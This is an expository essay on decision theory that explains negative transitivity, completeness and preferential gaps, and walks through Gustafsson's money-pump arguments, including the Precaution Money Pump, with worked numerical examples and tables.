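# The money pump for negative transitivity and its ties to completeness

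## What negative transitivity requires and how it relates to completeness

Negative transitivity is a condition on preferences in decision theory. It requires that if an agent prefers one option to another, any third option is worse than the first or better than the second. For example, someone might have no preference between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. They prefer the original law career to the same career at a slightly lower salary, but still have no preference between the lower-paid law career and the clarinet career. These preferences violate negative transitivity because the clarinet career is neither worse than the original law career nor better than the lower-paid one.

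The pair of careers comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the law career in Raz's version gets slightly better rather than slightly worse, and the example supports the small-improvement argument that two options can be neither better nor worse than each other nor equally good. These preferences are not cyclic, so the usual complaint against incoherent preferences does not apply, and if something is wrong with them, it must be something else.

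### Terms

The definitions below follow Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book that defends the axioms of expected utility theory (the view that rational agents rank options by their probability-weighted average utility) by showing how violators lose money. Write X ≿ Y, weak preference, when X is at least as preferred as Y. Three further relations come out of it:

- X ≻ Y, strict preference: X ≿ Y, and not Y ≿ X.
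- X ~ Y, indifference: X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X.
- X ∥ Y, a preferential gap: neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X.

For any two options X and Y, exactly one of X ≻ Y, Y ≻ X, X ~ Y and X ∥ Y holds. Completeness requires that X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X for every pair, so there are no gaps (X ∥ Y). Transitivity requires that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Acyclicity requires that no chain of strict preferences leads back to the option it started from.

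Negative transitivity concerns strict preference only, and it has two equivalent forms:

- If not X ≻ Y and not Y ≻ Z, then not X ≻ Z.
- If X ≻ Z, then for every Y, X ≻ Y or Y ≻ Z.

The two forms are contrapositives of each other. The name fits the first form, in which the absence of a preference passes along a chain. The second form is easier to use in proofs, and the example of the two careers violates it.

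A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, through which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. In the classic case from 1955, as Gustafsson tells it, a dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige means only $500 less in salary, but prefers assistant to full because it pays $1,000 more. Starting with the full professorship, the candidate pays $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back.

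A candidate who foresaw all of this would take the assistant post and refuse the next trade. This is backward induction, which means choosing now based on what one predicts one would choose later. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore also describes a pump that puts the payment first. Applied to the dean's contracts, the pump starts with the dean asking for a small fee to go away and leave the candidate with the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post in exchange, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant post. The candidate would accept the last offer, so the choice one step earlier is really between the associate and assistant posts, and the candidate would take the associate post. The choice at the start is therefore between paying the fee and ending up an associate professor, so the candidate pays.

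The full professorship minus the fee is a *souring* of the full professorship, an option just like it but certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. A⁻ denotes a souring of A. The pump is *forcing*, meaning that rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploitation at every step. The reasoning relies on *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that the rational status of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from it, not on options already passed up.

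### Three short results

Strict preference, as defined above, is asymmetric. An agent never has both X ≻ Y and Y ≻ X, because X ≻ Y requires Y ≿ X to be false and Y ≻ X requires it to be true.

Asymmetry and negative transitivity together make strict preference transitive. Suppose X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z. The second form of negative transitivity, applied to X ≻ Y with Z as the third option, implies that either X ≻ Z or Z ≻ Y. Since Y ≻ Z, asymmetry excludes Z ≻ Y, so X ≻ Z. Strict preference is therefore also acyclic, because for any chain X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, repeated use of transitivity gives X₁ ≻ Xₙ, and asymmetry then rules out Xₙ ≻ X₁. Anyone with a cycle of strict preferences, including the dean's candidate, therefore violates negative transitivity.

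If weak preference is complete, negative transitivity of ≻ is equivalent to transitivity of ≿, because "not X ≻ Y" and "Y ≿ X" are then interchangeable. If X ≻ Y fails, then either X ≿ Y fails, in which case completeness gives Y ≿ X, or X ≿ Y holds, in which case Y ≿ X must hold too. Conversely, Y ≿ X rules out X ≻ Y by definition. With these weak preferences substituted, the first form of negative transitivity becomes "if Y ≿ X and Z ≿ Y, then Z ≿ X", which is transitivity with the letters in a different order.

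Some textbooks start with strict preference instead. The economist David Kreps, for example, requires only that it be asymmetric and negatively transitive. *Problem Set 1*, a sheet of worked exercises on the economist Ariel Rubinstein's website, shows how to derive the usual axioms of completeness and transitivity from these two conditions, with X ≿ Y defined as "not Y ≻ X". By asymmetry, Y ≻ X and X ≻ Y never both hold, so at least one of X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X is true, which makes ≿ complete. It is also transitive, because if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then neither Y ≻ X nor Z ≻ Y holds. By negative transitivity, Z ≻ X doesn't hold either, so X ≿ Z.

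When weak preference is defined through strict preference, completeness follows from asymmetry alone, which hardly anyone would dispute, because every gap counts as indifference. In the career example, the lower-paid law career is now at least as preferred as the clarinet, and the clarinet is at least as preferred as law at the full salary, but lower-paid law is not at least as preferred as law at the full salary. Weak preference is therefore not transitive, because strict preference is not negatively transitive. The claim that rational preferences are complete is thus much stronger when weak preference is taken as basic than when it is defined through strict preference. From here on, weak preference is basic and gaps are possible.

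### Nine kinds of violation

Gustafsson does not name negative transitivity in the book's list of principles, but sorts violations of Transitivity by their pattern of strict preference, indifference and gap. The same method works for negative transitivity.

A violation of negative transitivity consists of a strict preference X ≻ Z and a third option Y that is neither worse than X nor better than Z. Since Y is not worse than X, either Y ≻ X, Y ~ X or Y ∥ X. Since Y is not better than Z, either Z ≻ Y, Z ~ Y or Z ∥ Y, which gives nine combinations in total.

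| X ≻ Z, and | Z ≻ Y | Z ~ Y | Z ∥ Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Y ≻ X** | strict cycle | indifference, no gap | one gap |
| **Y ~ X** | indifference, no gap | indifference, no gap | one gap |
| **Y ∥ X** | one gap | one gap | two gaps |

One combination is a strict cycle, as in the dean's contracts. Three involve indifference and no gap, and Gustafsson gives an example of a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. The drinker prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but cannot tell two lumps from either one or three. Two lumps are therefore neither worse than three nor better than one. Four combinations contain a single gap. The careers example has two gaps, with law at the full salary as X, the clarinet as Y and law at the lower salary as Z.

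Only the two-gap kind can occur when weak preference is transitive. In the four combinations without a gap, Z ≿ Y and Y ≿ X, so transitivity gives Z ≿ X, which contradicts X ≻ Z. If the only gap is between Y and X, then Z ≿ Y, and since X ≿ Z, transitivity gives X ≿ Y, which contradicts the gap. If the only gap is between Y and Z, then Y ≿ X and X ≿ Z give Y ≿ Z, which again contradicts the gap.

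Transitivity does not rule out two gaps, because Y stands in no weak preference to either of the other options. *Problem Set 1* gives the example of a parent who prefers one holiday destination to another exactly when all the children do. Suppose one child ranks the destinations a, b, c from best to worst and another ranks them c, a, b. The children agree only that a is better than b, so the parent prefers a to b and has no preference between c and either of them. The parent's strict preferences are transitive but violate negative transitivity. The exercise also proves that, on a finite set of options, any asymmetric and transitive strict preference consists of the comparisons on which some collection of complete rankings all agree. People who weigh several considerations and will not trade them off against one another should therefore expect to have two-gap preferences fairly often.

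### When a gap breaks the condition

Preferences can have gaps and still satisfy negative transitivity. Suppose an agent with an ordinary complete ranking is indifferent between an apple and an orange and prefers either to a pear. If we replace that indifference, and every other indifference between distinct options, with a gap, the preferences become incomplete. Negative transitivity still holds, because it depends only on strict preferences, and none of those have changed.

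Gustafsson notes that indifference and gaps are both symmetric, and that an agent who made the same replacement, swapping all of one for the other, would be no easier to exploit than before. Unless something else separates the two relations, whether an agent has complete preferences makes no difference to how it can be exploited. On Gustafsson's account, the relations differ in how small losses affect them. If an agent is indifferent between an apple and an orange, charging a cent for the apple should make it prefer the orange. If the agent has a gap between them instead, the gap can remain after the charge. Gustafsson makes this a principle, Weak Insensitivity to Souring. Whenever X ∥ Y, at least one of the two options has a souring (a worse version) that leaves the gap in place, so there is either an X⁻ with X ≻ X⁻ ∥ Y or a Y⁻ with Y ≻ Y⁻ ∥ X.

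There might be gaps that the slightest souring would close. Gustafsson treats the options in such cases as indifferent, because they behave as the later arguments need indifferent options to behave, and so calls the principle a stipulation rather than an assumption. That seems fair, but it narrows what a defence of completeness can establish, since the defence now targets only gaps that persist through at least some small loss. An agent whose gaps all close at the slightest loss already counts as complete for these purposes.

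Under Weak Insensitivity to Souring, every preferential gap produces a violation of negative transitivity. Suppose X ∥ Y and the gap survives a souring of X. Then X ≻ X⁻, while Y stands in a gap to both, which is the two-gap pattern. If the gap instead survives a souring of Y, the same holds with X and Y exchanged. Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, a forcing pump against incomplete preferences, exploits this pattern too. Negative transitivity therefore entails completeness, and when preferences are complete, it is equivalent to transitivity of ≿. So, under the stipulation, strict preference is negatively transitive if and only if weak preference is complete and transitive. An argument against every violation of negative transitivity would have to support both completeness and transitivity.

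### A related equivalence under ambiguity

Work on ambiguity, where the agent does not know the probabilities of the relevant events, also links the two conditions. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study preferences over acts, which assign a lottery to each possible state of the world. A constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. Their axiom of negative constant-bound transitivity requires that, for any act f and constant acts x and y, if x ≿ f and f ≿ y both fail, then x ≿ y also fails.

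Suppose an agent thinks the chance of rain is between 30 and 70 per cent, and ranks one act at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high for every probability in that range. A bet that yields 1 unit of utility if it rains and nothing otherwise has an expected utility between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent can't rank the bet against a sure 0.5 or a sure 0.45, although a sure 0.5 is better than a sure 0.45. These two gaps, between the bet and each sure amount, violate both the axiom and ordinary negative transitivity, even though the agent's weak preferences are transitive.

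Nakamura and Yanagita prove that their axiom is equivalent to completeness given three other axioms. Reflexivity requires every act to be at least as preferred as itself. Independence means that mixing two acts with a third, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Unambiguous transitivity means that if one act is weakly preferred to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is weakly preferred to the third, provided one of the two initial preferences holds state by state.

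To derive completeness from the axiom, suppose there is a gap between f and g. Choose a third act h that offsets g's variation across states, so that an even mix of g and h is worth the same as some constant act x in every state. By independence, there is still a gap after f and g are each mixed evenly with h. Unambiguous transitivity lets us replace the mix of g and h with x, so there is a gap between x and the mix of f and h. The axiom then implies that x is not at least as preferred as itself, which contradicts reflexivity. For the converse, suppose preferences are complete but x ≿ y holds while x ≿ f and f ≿ y both fail. Completeness gives y ≿ f. Since x is at least as good as y in every state, unambiguous transitivity gives x ≿ f, a contradiction.

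The lemma, however, concerns weak preference, which affects how far it carries over to strict preference. If the axiom covered all acts, rather than only constant ones in the outer positions, completeness would follow directly from reflexivity, because if neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X, then not X ≿ X. The difficult part is getting the same result from the restricted version. This direct argument doesn't work for strict preference, because X ≻ X never holds and denying it contradicts nothing. A gap conflicts with negative transitivity only if there is a third option that is ranked against one side and not the other. In Gustafsson's framework, the souring is that option.

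## How the exploitation works, step by step

The pump that exploits the dean's candidate does not work on an agent whose preferences merely have gaps. The pump ends with an offer that the candidate prefers to the full professorship, so the candidate can't count on keeping the professorship by refusing the earlier offers. An agent with A ≻ A⁻ ∥ B ∥ A has no preference cycle and prefers neither A⁻ nor B to A. Suppose an exploiter asks this agent for a fee and, if it won't pay, offers to swap A for B. The agent can safely refuse the fee, because it will end up with A or B, and neither is worse than A⁻. Gustafsson points out that the argument similarly fails for agents who are indifferent between A and the last option on offer, because nothing requires them to accept the last trade.

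### An agent with two scales

Gustafsson describes the pumps for gaps without numbers, but a numerical example makes them easier to check. Suppose an agent scores every option on two scales, and X is at least as preferred as Y exactly when X scores at least as high on both. A scores 10 and 4, B scores 4 and 10, and each payment lowers both scores by one point. A⁻⁻, a souring of A⁻, is A after two payments.

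| Option | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| A⁻ | 9 | 3 |
| A⁻⁻ | 8 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 10 |
| B⁻ | 3 | 9 |

Every version of A scores at least 8 on the first scale and at most 4 on the second, while every version of B scores at most 4 on the first and at least 9 on the second. All six pairs that match a version of A with a version of B are therefore gaps. In the other four pairs, the option with fewer payments scores higher on both scales, so A ≻ A⁻, A ≻ A⁻⁻, A⁻ ≻ A⁻⁻ and B ≻ B⁻. These preferences are transitive, and A, A⁻ and B form the two-gap pattern from the career example.

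### The Single-Souring Money Pump

Gustafsson's simplest attempt to exploit such an agent has two choice points, or nodes. The agent starts with A and knows in advance what the exploiter will offer.

1. Keep A, or trade it for B and go on to node 2.
2. Keep B, or trade it for A⁻.

In the career example, a lawyer would give up the job to play the clarinet and then return to the law at a lower salary. Neither trade goes against the lawyer's preferences, because there is a preferential gap between the options in each. Together, the trades take the lawyer from (10, 4) to (9, 3), which is worse on both scales.

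An agent that makes both trades violates what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability, the main assumption behind money-pump arguments. The principle applies to an agent that knows which decision problem it faces and could have X by refusing all of an exploiter's offers. Such an agent must not follow a plan that leaves it with a souring of X that it likes less than X.

But the agent might also stop at B. Neither option at node 2 is preferred to the other, so rationality doesn't require the second trade. This makes the pump *non-forcing*, meaning that going along with the exploitation is never irrational but at some step isn't required. The exploiter may therefore end up having swapped B for A without collecting any payment.

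If the agent ends up with A⁻, one could blame the choice at node 2. Someone who reasons by forward induction, assuming that their past choices were rational, would argue that giving up A made sense only as a way to get B, so they must now keep B. Gustafsson objects that A is no longer available at node 2, so the chance to keep it is a sunk cost. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he adds that none of the options still available at node 2 dominates A⁻. This is right, since B is at (4, 10) and A⁻ is at (9, 3). The agent has reason to regret giving up A at node 1, but not turning down B.

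### Why a cautious agent keeps A

Gustafsson concludes that the agent should never have left node 1, and generalises this into a principle called Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent knows that it can either take X now or go on to a choice between Y and X⁻, a soured version of X that it likes less. Under the principle, the agent must take X if it doesn't prefer Y to X⁻.

The derivation uses Decision-Tree Separability and three further principles:

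- **The Irrationality of Single Sourings.** In a decision problem of this shape, giving up X and then choosing X⁻ is an irrational sequence of choices. Unlike the Principle of Unexploitability, this applies even if taking X isn't how the agent walks away from the exploiter.
- **The Principle of Rational Decomposition.** If an agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational but its sequence of choices is, at least one of those choices is irrational.
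- **The Principle of Future-Choice Independence.** Whether a choice, belief or preference is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. It may still depend on what the agent expects to choose.

Suppose, for contradiction, that an agent gives up A at node 1 without violating any requirement of rationality.

1. Consider what would be true if the agent chose A⁻ at node 2, whether or not it actually does. Its beliefs and preferences up to that point would be the same, and by Future-Choice Independence they would be no less rational.
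2. By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, giving up A and then choosing A⁻ would be an irrational sequence.
3. By Rational Decomposition, one of the two choices would be irrational.
4. By Decision-Tree Separability, it could not be the choice at node 2, where the agent only has to compare A⁻ with B and doesn't prefer B. It would have to be the choice at node 1.
5. By Future-Choice Independence, giving up A at node 1 is then irrational even if the agent goes on to choose B, which contradicts the supposition.

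An agent that follows the precaution principle therefore keeps A, and the Single-Souring Money Pump gets nothing out of it.

Rational Decomposition applies only if the agent's preferences are not themselves irrational, but Gustafsson eventually wants to prove that these preferences are irrational. He can do this without contradiction by assuming for the sake of argument that gaps are rational, deriving the precaution principle on that basis, and then showing that an agent with gaps who follows the principle must pay for what it could have kept for free.

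### Tie-breaking rules and mistaken predictions

The precaution principle looks odd when the agent knows what it will do. Suppose the agent always picks B in choices like the one at node 2 and is certain that it will do so this time. Giving up A then seems harmless, since the agent will end up with B, which is no worse than A.

Gustafsson replies that the derivation assumes nothing about what the agent believes, so its premises should be just as plausible for an agent that is certain. Blocking the derivation would require the stronger claim that breaking the tie-breaking rule at node 2 is irrational. That claim contradicts Decision-Tree Separability, because B and A⁻ are the same two options whether or not the agent has such a rule. In the forum comments, Gustafsson therefore divides the argument into a money pump that relies on Decision-Tree Separability and a separate defence of that principle.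 Policies of sticking to an earlier plan are a matter for the defence.

In a note, Gustafsson discusses a counterexample to Rational Decomposition proposed by Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose we treat an agent with gaps as undecided between several complete rankings. Here, the first scale gives the ranking A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, and the second gives B ≻ A ≻ A⁻. Trading A for B would not be irrational, because the second ranking favours it, and trading B for A⁻ would not be irrational, because the first ranking favours it. But making both trades would be irrational, because the agent would end up with A⁻ instead of A, and both rankings put A above A⁻.

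Gustafsson objects that this version relies on myopic choice, in which the agent treats each choice as if it were its only one. Rabinowicz suggested a repair in which the agent looks ahead but is highly, and wrongly, confident that it will choose B at node 2. Gustafsson answers with the main argument for Rational Decomposition, which is that agents can only act at particular moments, so if nothing an agent believes, prefers or chooses at any moment is irrational, a requirement against the whole sequence can never keep it from completing that sequence.

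This reply supports Rational Decomposition, but it doesn't settle which premise to reject. Someone persuaded by the repaired example could say that the agent made a wrong prediction, as sensible people sometimes do, and that the sequence wasn't irrational. They would then keep Rational Decomposition and reject the Irrationality of Single Sourings, which implies that the sequence is irrational whatever the agent expected to choose.

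### The Precaution Money Pump

An exploiter might instead try the Dual-Souring Money Pump on a cautious agent. The agent first decides whether to choose between A and B⁻ or between B and A⁻. Being cautious doesn't help, because each branch contains a souring of something in the other. The agent may end up paying for an option it could have had for free. But it may also end up with B without paying, so the exploiter again isn't assured of a profit.

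The Precaution Money Pump removes this uncertainty by turning the agent's caution against it. The agent starts with A and faces up to four choices:

1. Take A⁻, or go on.
2. Take A⁻⁻, or go on.
3. Take B, or go on.
4. Take B⁻, or keep A.

The exploiter first asks for a fee to go away, then asks for a larger fee, then offers to swap A for B, and finally offers to swap A for B⁻. If the agent refuses everything, it keeps A. The agent reasons backwards from the last node.

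**Node 4.** A is (10, 4) and B⁻ is (3, 9). There is a gap between them, so the agent might choose either.

At node 3, the agent can take B, at (4, 10), or go on to the choice between A and B⁻. B⁻ is a souring of B, and the agent does not prefer A to B⁻. The precaution principle, with B as X and A as Y, requires it to take B. It doesn't prefer B to A, but going on might leave it with B⁻ and can't lead to anything it prefers to B.

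**Node 2.** Since the agent would take B at node 3, it is effectively choosing between A⁻⁻, at (8, 2), and B, at (4, 10). There is a gap between these options too, so the agent might choose either.

**At node 1**, the agent can take A⁻, at (9, 3), or go on to what is effectively a choice between A⁻⁻ and B. A⁻⁻ is a souring of A⁻, and the agent does not prefer B to A⁻⁻. The precaution principle, now with A⁻ as X and B as Y, therefore requires the agent to take A⁻.

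The agent ends up with (9, 3), which is worse on both scales than the (10, 4) it could have had by refusing every offer. The exploiter collects the fee at node 1 and never has to hand over B. If the precaution principle is correct, this pump is forcing, because rationality requires the agent to pay at node 1.

Gustafsson notes that an exploiter can increase the loss by repeating the scheme backwards, so that the agent begins by paying a large sum to avoid a long series of similar offers. In the two-scale example, adding four offers before the original four doubles the loss. The added offers are, in order, A after two payments, A after three payments, B after one payment and B after two payments. If the agent refuses all of these, it will pay once in the original pump and end up with A⁻. By the same reasoning as before, it therefore pays twice at the very start, for a score of (8, 2).

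Comparing expected scores shows how much the argument depends on the precaution principle. Suppose the agent thinks it would keep A at node 4 with probability p, and compares uncertain prospects by their expected scores on both scales. Going on from node 3 is then worth (3 + 7p, 9 − 5p), and the agent prefers B, at (4, 10), only if p is at most 1/7. If it gives A and B⁻ equal chances, going on is worth (6.5, 6.5), and there is a gap between that and B. Now suppose the agent is sure that it would take B at node 3 and thinks it would take A⁻⁻ at node 2 with probability q. It prefers paying at node 1 to going on only if q is at least 7/8. Outside these ranges, expected scores alone don't require the agent to pay, so the argument needs the precaution principle. The principle applies however unlikely the bad outcome is, and whether that is acceptable depends on the derivation above, which doesn't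 involve probabilities.

### Trust after an irrational choice

Backward induction faces a familiar objection. If going on at node 1 is irrational, an agent that reaches node 3 has already chosen irrationally. It may no longer be rational, and even if it is, it may no longer trust itself to choose rationally later. Predictions about what it would do at node 4 then seem unreliable.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this problem for cyclic preferences. It introduced the upfront pump that the dean could use, in which backward induction prescribes a choice at each node that ends the decision problem. For cyclic preferences, the argument needs to assume only that the agent stays rational, and trusts its future rationality, at nodes it can reach without choosing irrationally. An older pump by Rabinowicz, in which the exploiter repeats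 any offer the agent refuses, lacks this feature. In that pump, an agent that doubts its rationality after an irrational refusal may have no reason to follow the rest of the plan.

The Precaution Money Pump also lacks the feature, because continuing at node 2 is not irrational by backward induction and leads to another choice. Gustafsson still manages with the same weak assumption by using three proofs by contradiction.

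Suppose first that the agent can reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 without choosing irrationally. Then it is still rational and still trusts itself at all three nodes. At node 4 it might choose either A or B⁻, so the precaution principle makes it irrational to go on at node 3. But the agent can reach node 4 only by going on at node 3, so the supposition is false.

Now suppose that the agent can reach nodes 2 and 3 without choosing irrationally. We know that going on is irrational at one of the first three nodes, so under this supposition it must be irrational at node 3. The agent would therefore take B there, which makes node 2 effectively a choice between A⁻⁻ and B. Since the agent might choose either, the precaution principle makes it irrational to go on at node 1, which contradicts the supposition that the agent can rationally reach node 2.

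Finally, suppose the agent can reach node 2 without choosing irrationally. Going on must then be irrational at node 2, so the agent would take A⁻⁻ there. At node 1 it is therefore effectively choosing between A⁻ (9, 3) and A⁻⁻ (8, 2). It prefers A⁻, so going on is irrational at node 1, which again contradicts the supposition. The agent must therefore pay at node 1. The proof does not rely on any prediction about how the agent would behave after an irrational choice.

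### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions. The first three in the table are requirements of rationality, and the others are principles of other kinds.

| Assumption | Role in the argument |
|---|---|
| Backward induction at nodes the agent can reach without irrational choices | Lets the agent act on predictions about its later choices |
| Principle of Unexploitability | Makes it irrational to end up with A⁻ when refusing every offer gives A |
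| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | Ensures that a gap which survives a souring of one option also survives a souring of the other |
| Decision-Tree Separability | Rules out blaming the later choice of A⁻ over B |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | Makes the sequence that ends in A⁻ irrational |
| Principle of Future-Choice Independence | Extends the verdict on giving up A to agents that go on to choose B |
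| Principle of Rational Decomposition | Traces an irrational sequence to an irrational choice |
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | Guarantees that every gap survives some souring |
| Possibility of the Precaution Money Pump | Ensures that an agent with gaps could face these four choices |
| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | Turns a forced violation in one possible situation into a verdict on the preferences themselves |

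Preferential Invulnerability makes it irrelevant that hardly anyone will ever meet such an exploiter. Gustafsson holds that there is no rational luck, so whether an agent is rational cannot depend on which situations it happens to face. But the situation must be possible, and one could deny that it is if the outcomes cannot occur in the required order.

The list contains neither transitivity nor any other axiom of expected utility theory. The Irrationality of Single Sourings, Future-Choice Independence and Rational Decomposition serve only to derive the precaution principle, so a reader who accepts that principle without proof can drop all three.

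## Which violations the money pump reaches and which need another argument

Gustafsson designed the Precaution Money Pump for agents with preferential gaps, but the reasoning at its four nodes uses only facts about strict preference:

- A ≻ A⁻, which makes the payment at node 1 a loss.
- A⁻ ≻ A⁻⁻ and not B ≻ A⁻⁻, which bring node 1 under the precaution principle.
- B ≻ B⁻ and not A ≻ B⁻, which do the same for node 3.

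The pump works whether the agent has a gap between A and B⁻ or is indifferent between them. It therefore depends only on the pattern of strict preferences, as negative transitivity does. But some preferences violate negative transitivity without fitting the pump's pattern. Gustafsson does not make this comparison.

### The interval-order condition

Any agent with the preferences just listed violates negative transitivity. Suppose it didn't. Since A⁻ ≻ A⁻⁻ but B is not strictly preferred to A⁻⁻, negative transitivity would give A⁻ ≻ B. Strict preference would also be transitive, so A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ B⁻ would give A ≻ B⁻, which is false.

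If strict preference is transitive, such an agent also violates a weaker requirement, the *interval-order condition*:

- If X ≻ Y and Z ≻ W, then X ≻ W or Z ≻ Y.

In the pump, A ≻ A⁻⁻ and B ≻ B⁻, but neither A ≻ B⁻ nor B ≻ A⁻⁻. These preferences violate the interval order condition, which says that if X ≻ Y and Z ≻ W, then X ≻ W or Z ≻ Y. The name comes from agents who assign each option an interval of values and prefer one option to another only when its whole interval lies higher. Negative transitivity implies the condition. If X ≻ Y and Z ≻ W, negative transitivity gives X ≻ Z or Z ≻ Y. If Z ≻ Y, the condition is met. If X ≻ Z, it is also met, because X ≻ Z and Z ≻ W give X ≻ W by transitivity.

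The pump reaches every violation of the interval-order condition if we also assume Gustafsson's Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, which requires that if X ≻ Y, there is a souring X⁻ with X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y. The idea is that anyone who prefers X to Y does so by some margin, and would give up something to get X instead.

Suppose X ≻ Y and Z ≻ W, but neither X ≻ W nor Z ≻ Y. Applying the assumption twice to X ≻ Y gives X ≻ X⁻ ≻ X⁻⁻ ≻ Y, and applying it to Z ≻ W gives Z ≻ Z⁻ ≻ W. The agent can't prefer Z to X⁻⁻, because transitivity would then give Z ≻ Y. It can't prefer X to Z⁻ either, because that would give X ≻ W. These are the preferences the pump needs, with X as A and Z as B.

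### An agent with a threshold

Suppose an agent gives every option a number and prefers one option to another only when its number is higher by more than 1. Among three options worth 10, 9.4 and 8.8, it prefers the 10 to the 8.8 but has no preference between the 9.4 and either of the others, so it violates negative transitivity.

But it satisfies the interval-order condition. Let x, y, z and w be the values of X, Y, Z and W. Then (x − y) + (z − w) = (x − w) + (z − y). If x − y and z − w both exceed 1, this sum exceeds 2, so at least one of x − w and z − y must exceed 1.

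The pump fails on this agent. Let A be worth 10. The agent minds a payment only if it is more than 1, so let each payment be 1.1. Then A⁻ is worth 8.9 and A⁻⁻ is worth 7.8. If the agent doesn't prefer B to A⁻⁻, B is worth at most 8.8 and B⁻ at most 7.7. The agent would then keep A at node 4. Foreseeing this, it refuses every earlier offer, because it prefers A to each of B, A⁻⁻ and A⁻.

The agent also violates Unidimensional Continuity. The condition requires a souring between the 10 and the 8.8, which would have to be worth less than 9 and more than 9.8, which is impossible. Preferences between options more than 2 apart do satisfy the condition, but this agent's violations of negative transitivity never involve them, because the third option must be within 1 of both the others.

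One could declare the agent irrational for violating Unidimensional Continuity, but no exploitation would support that verdict. The agent prefers the 10 to the 8.8 and would still prefer it after paying 0.1, but doesn't regard that payment as a loss.

An agent with a threshold can still be money-pumped if it applies the threshold only when comparing different kinds of thing, and always prefers an option to the same option at a higher price. With A at 10, B at 9.4 and payments of 0.1, it now has A ≻ A⁻ ≻ A⁻⁻ and B ≻ B⁻, but no preference between any version of A and any version of B, so the pump works. For example, someone might be unable to decide between two flats unless one is clearly better, but still prefer to pay less rent for either.

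Gustafsson considers a similar worry about agents who care only about discrete things, such as the smallest noticeable differences in pleasure. The suggested repair replaces a certain small loss with a small chance of a larger one. The exploiter then collects only some of the time but still risks nothing. Whether this works against the threshold agent depends on how the agent ranks gambles. If it applies the threshold to expected values, it ignores a 5 per cent chance of losing 1.1, because the expected loss is only 0.055.

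### Must a gap absorb losses on both sides?

If the threshold agent's missing preferences are gaps, it also violates Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity, because when there is a gap between two options, it can be possible to make one of them noticeably worse without losing the gap, but not the other. Let A be worth 10 and B 9.4. Lowering A to 8.9 makes it noticeably worse but leaves a gap with B. Lowering B by enough to notice takes it below 8.4, where the agent prefers A.

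Gustafsson argues that a gap involves perplexity about how two options compare, and that if the perplexity remains after a loss to one option, it should also remain after a loss to the other. This is plausible for the two careers, because law and music each have attractions that the other lacks, and a small pay cut in either leaves those attractions in place. It is less plausible when the perplexity comes from coarse discrimination. The agent can't tell 10 from 9.4, but a smaller loss is enough to make the difference noticeable if it falls on the lower option.

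Even the agent that notices prices can violate the principle. If A is worth 10 and B exactly 9, A can lose 0.1 without closing the gap, while any loss to B closes it. The argument still works, because the same agent can be exploited through other pairs, such as options worth 10 and 9.4, and one possible case is enough. A weaker principle would therefore be sufficient, namely that an agent with gaps has at least one gap that stays open after some loss to either option. The original threshold agent has no such gap, so even the weaker principle would not cover it.

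Another objection is that some prospects have no sourings. For example, someone might be unable to compare existing with never existing, and it is hard to see what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. Gustafsson answers by restricting the principle to prospects whose outcomes could occur in decision problems the agent might face.

### From any violation to one with a souring

A violation of negative transitivity doesn't have to contain a souring. For example, the agent might prefer law to teaching but have no preference between the clarinet and either of them. In general, a violation occurs whenever A ≻ C but neither A ≻ B nor B ≻ C.

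Unidimensional Continuity supplies a souring of A, A⁻, such that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ C. If the agent preferred B to A⁻, transitivity of strict preference would give B ≻ C, which is false. So B is neither worse than A nor better than A⁻, and A, B and A⁻ also violate negative transitivity. Repeating this step gives A⁻⁻. The pump then needs only a B⁻ that the agent likes less than B but not less than A, and Symmetry provides one when the missing preferences are gaps.

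The derivation uses transitivity of strict preference, which Gustafsson defends only after defending Completeness. That defence uses Completeness to rule out A ≻ B ≻ C ∥ A, and then a separate money pump against A ≻ B ≻ C ~ A. So anyone who tries to derive Completeness from an argument against violations of negative transitivity seems to be assuming it already.

The circle is avoidable because the separate pump works equally well with a gap. It uses a sweetening C⁺, an option just like C but certainly better in one respect, with B ≻ C⁺ ≻ C. Gustafsson assumes that such a sweetening exists whenever B ≻ C. The exploiter offers A⁻, B, C⁺ and C, in that order, and an agent that refuses every offer keeps A.

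At the third offer, the agent can take C⁺ or go on to a choice between C and A. Gustafsson notes that the precaution principle requires it to take C⁺, because C is a souring of C⁺ and the agent doesn't prefer A to C. This requirement also holds if A and C are in a gap. Since the agent would take C⁺ at the third offer and prefers B to C⁺, it would take B at the second. It prefers A⁻ to B, so it pays at the first. Someone who accepts the precaution principle can therefore defend transitivity of strict preference without first establishing Completeness.

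### Turning indifference into a cycle

The violations that involve indifference but no preferential gap fall into two patterns, A ≻ B ≻ C ~ A and A ≻ B ~ C ~ A. Gustafsson gives two ways to turn these into strict cycles, to which the upfront pump from the dean's office example then applies.

The *souring approach* breaks the indifferences by making options slightly worse. It assumes Unidimensional IP-Transitivity, which requires that an agent who is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Y to a soured version, Y⁻, also prefers X to Y⁻.

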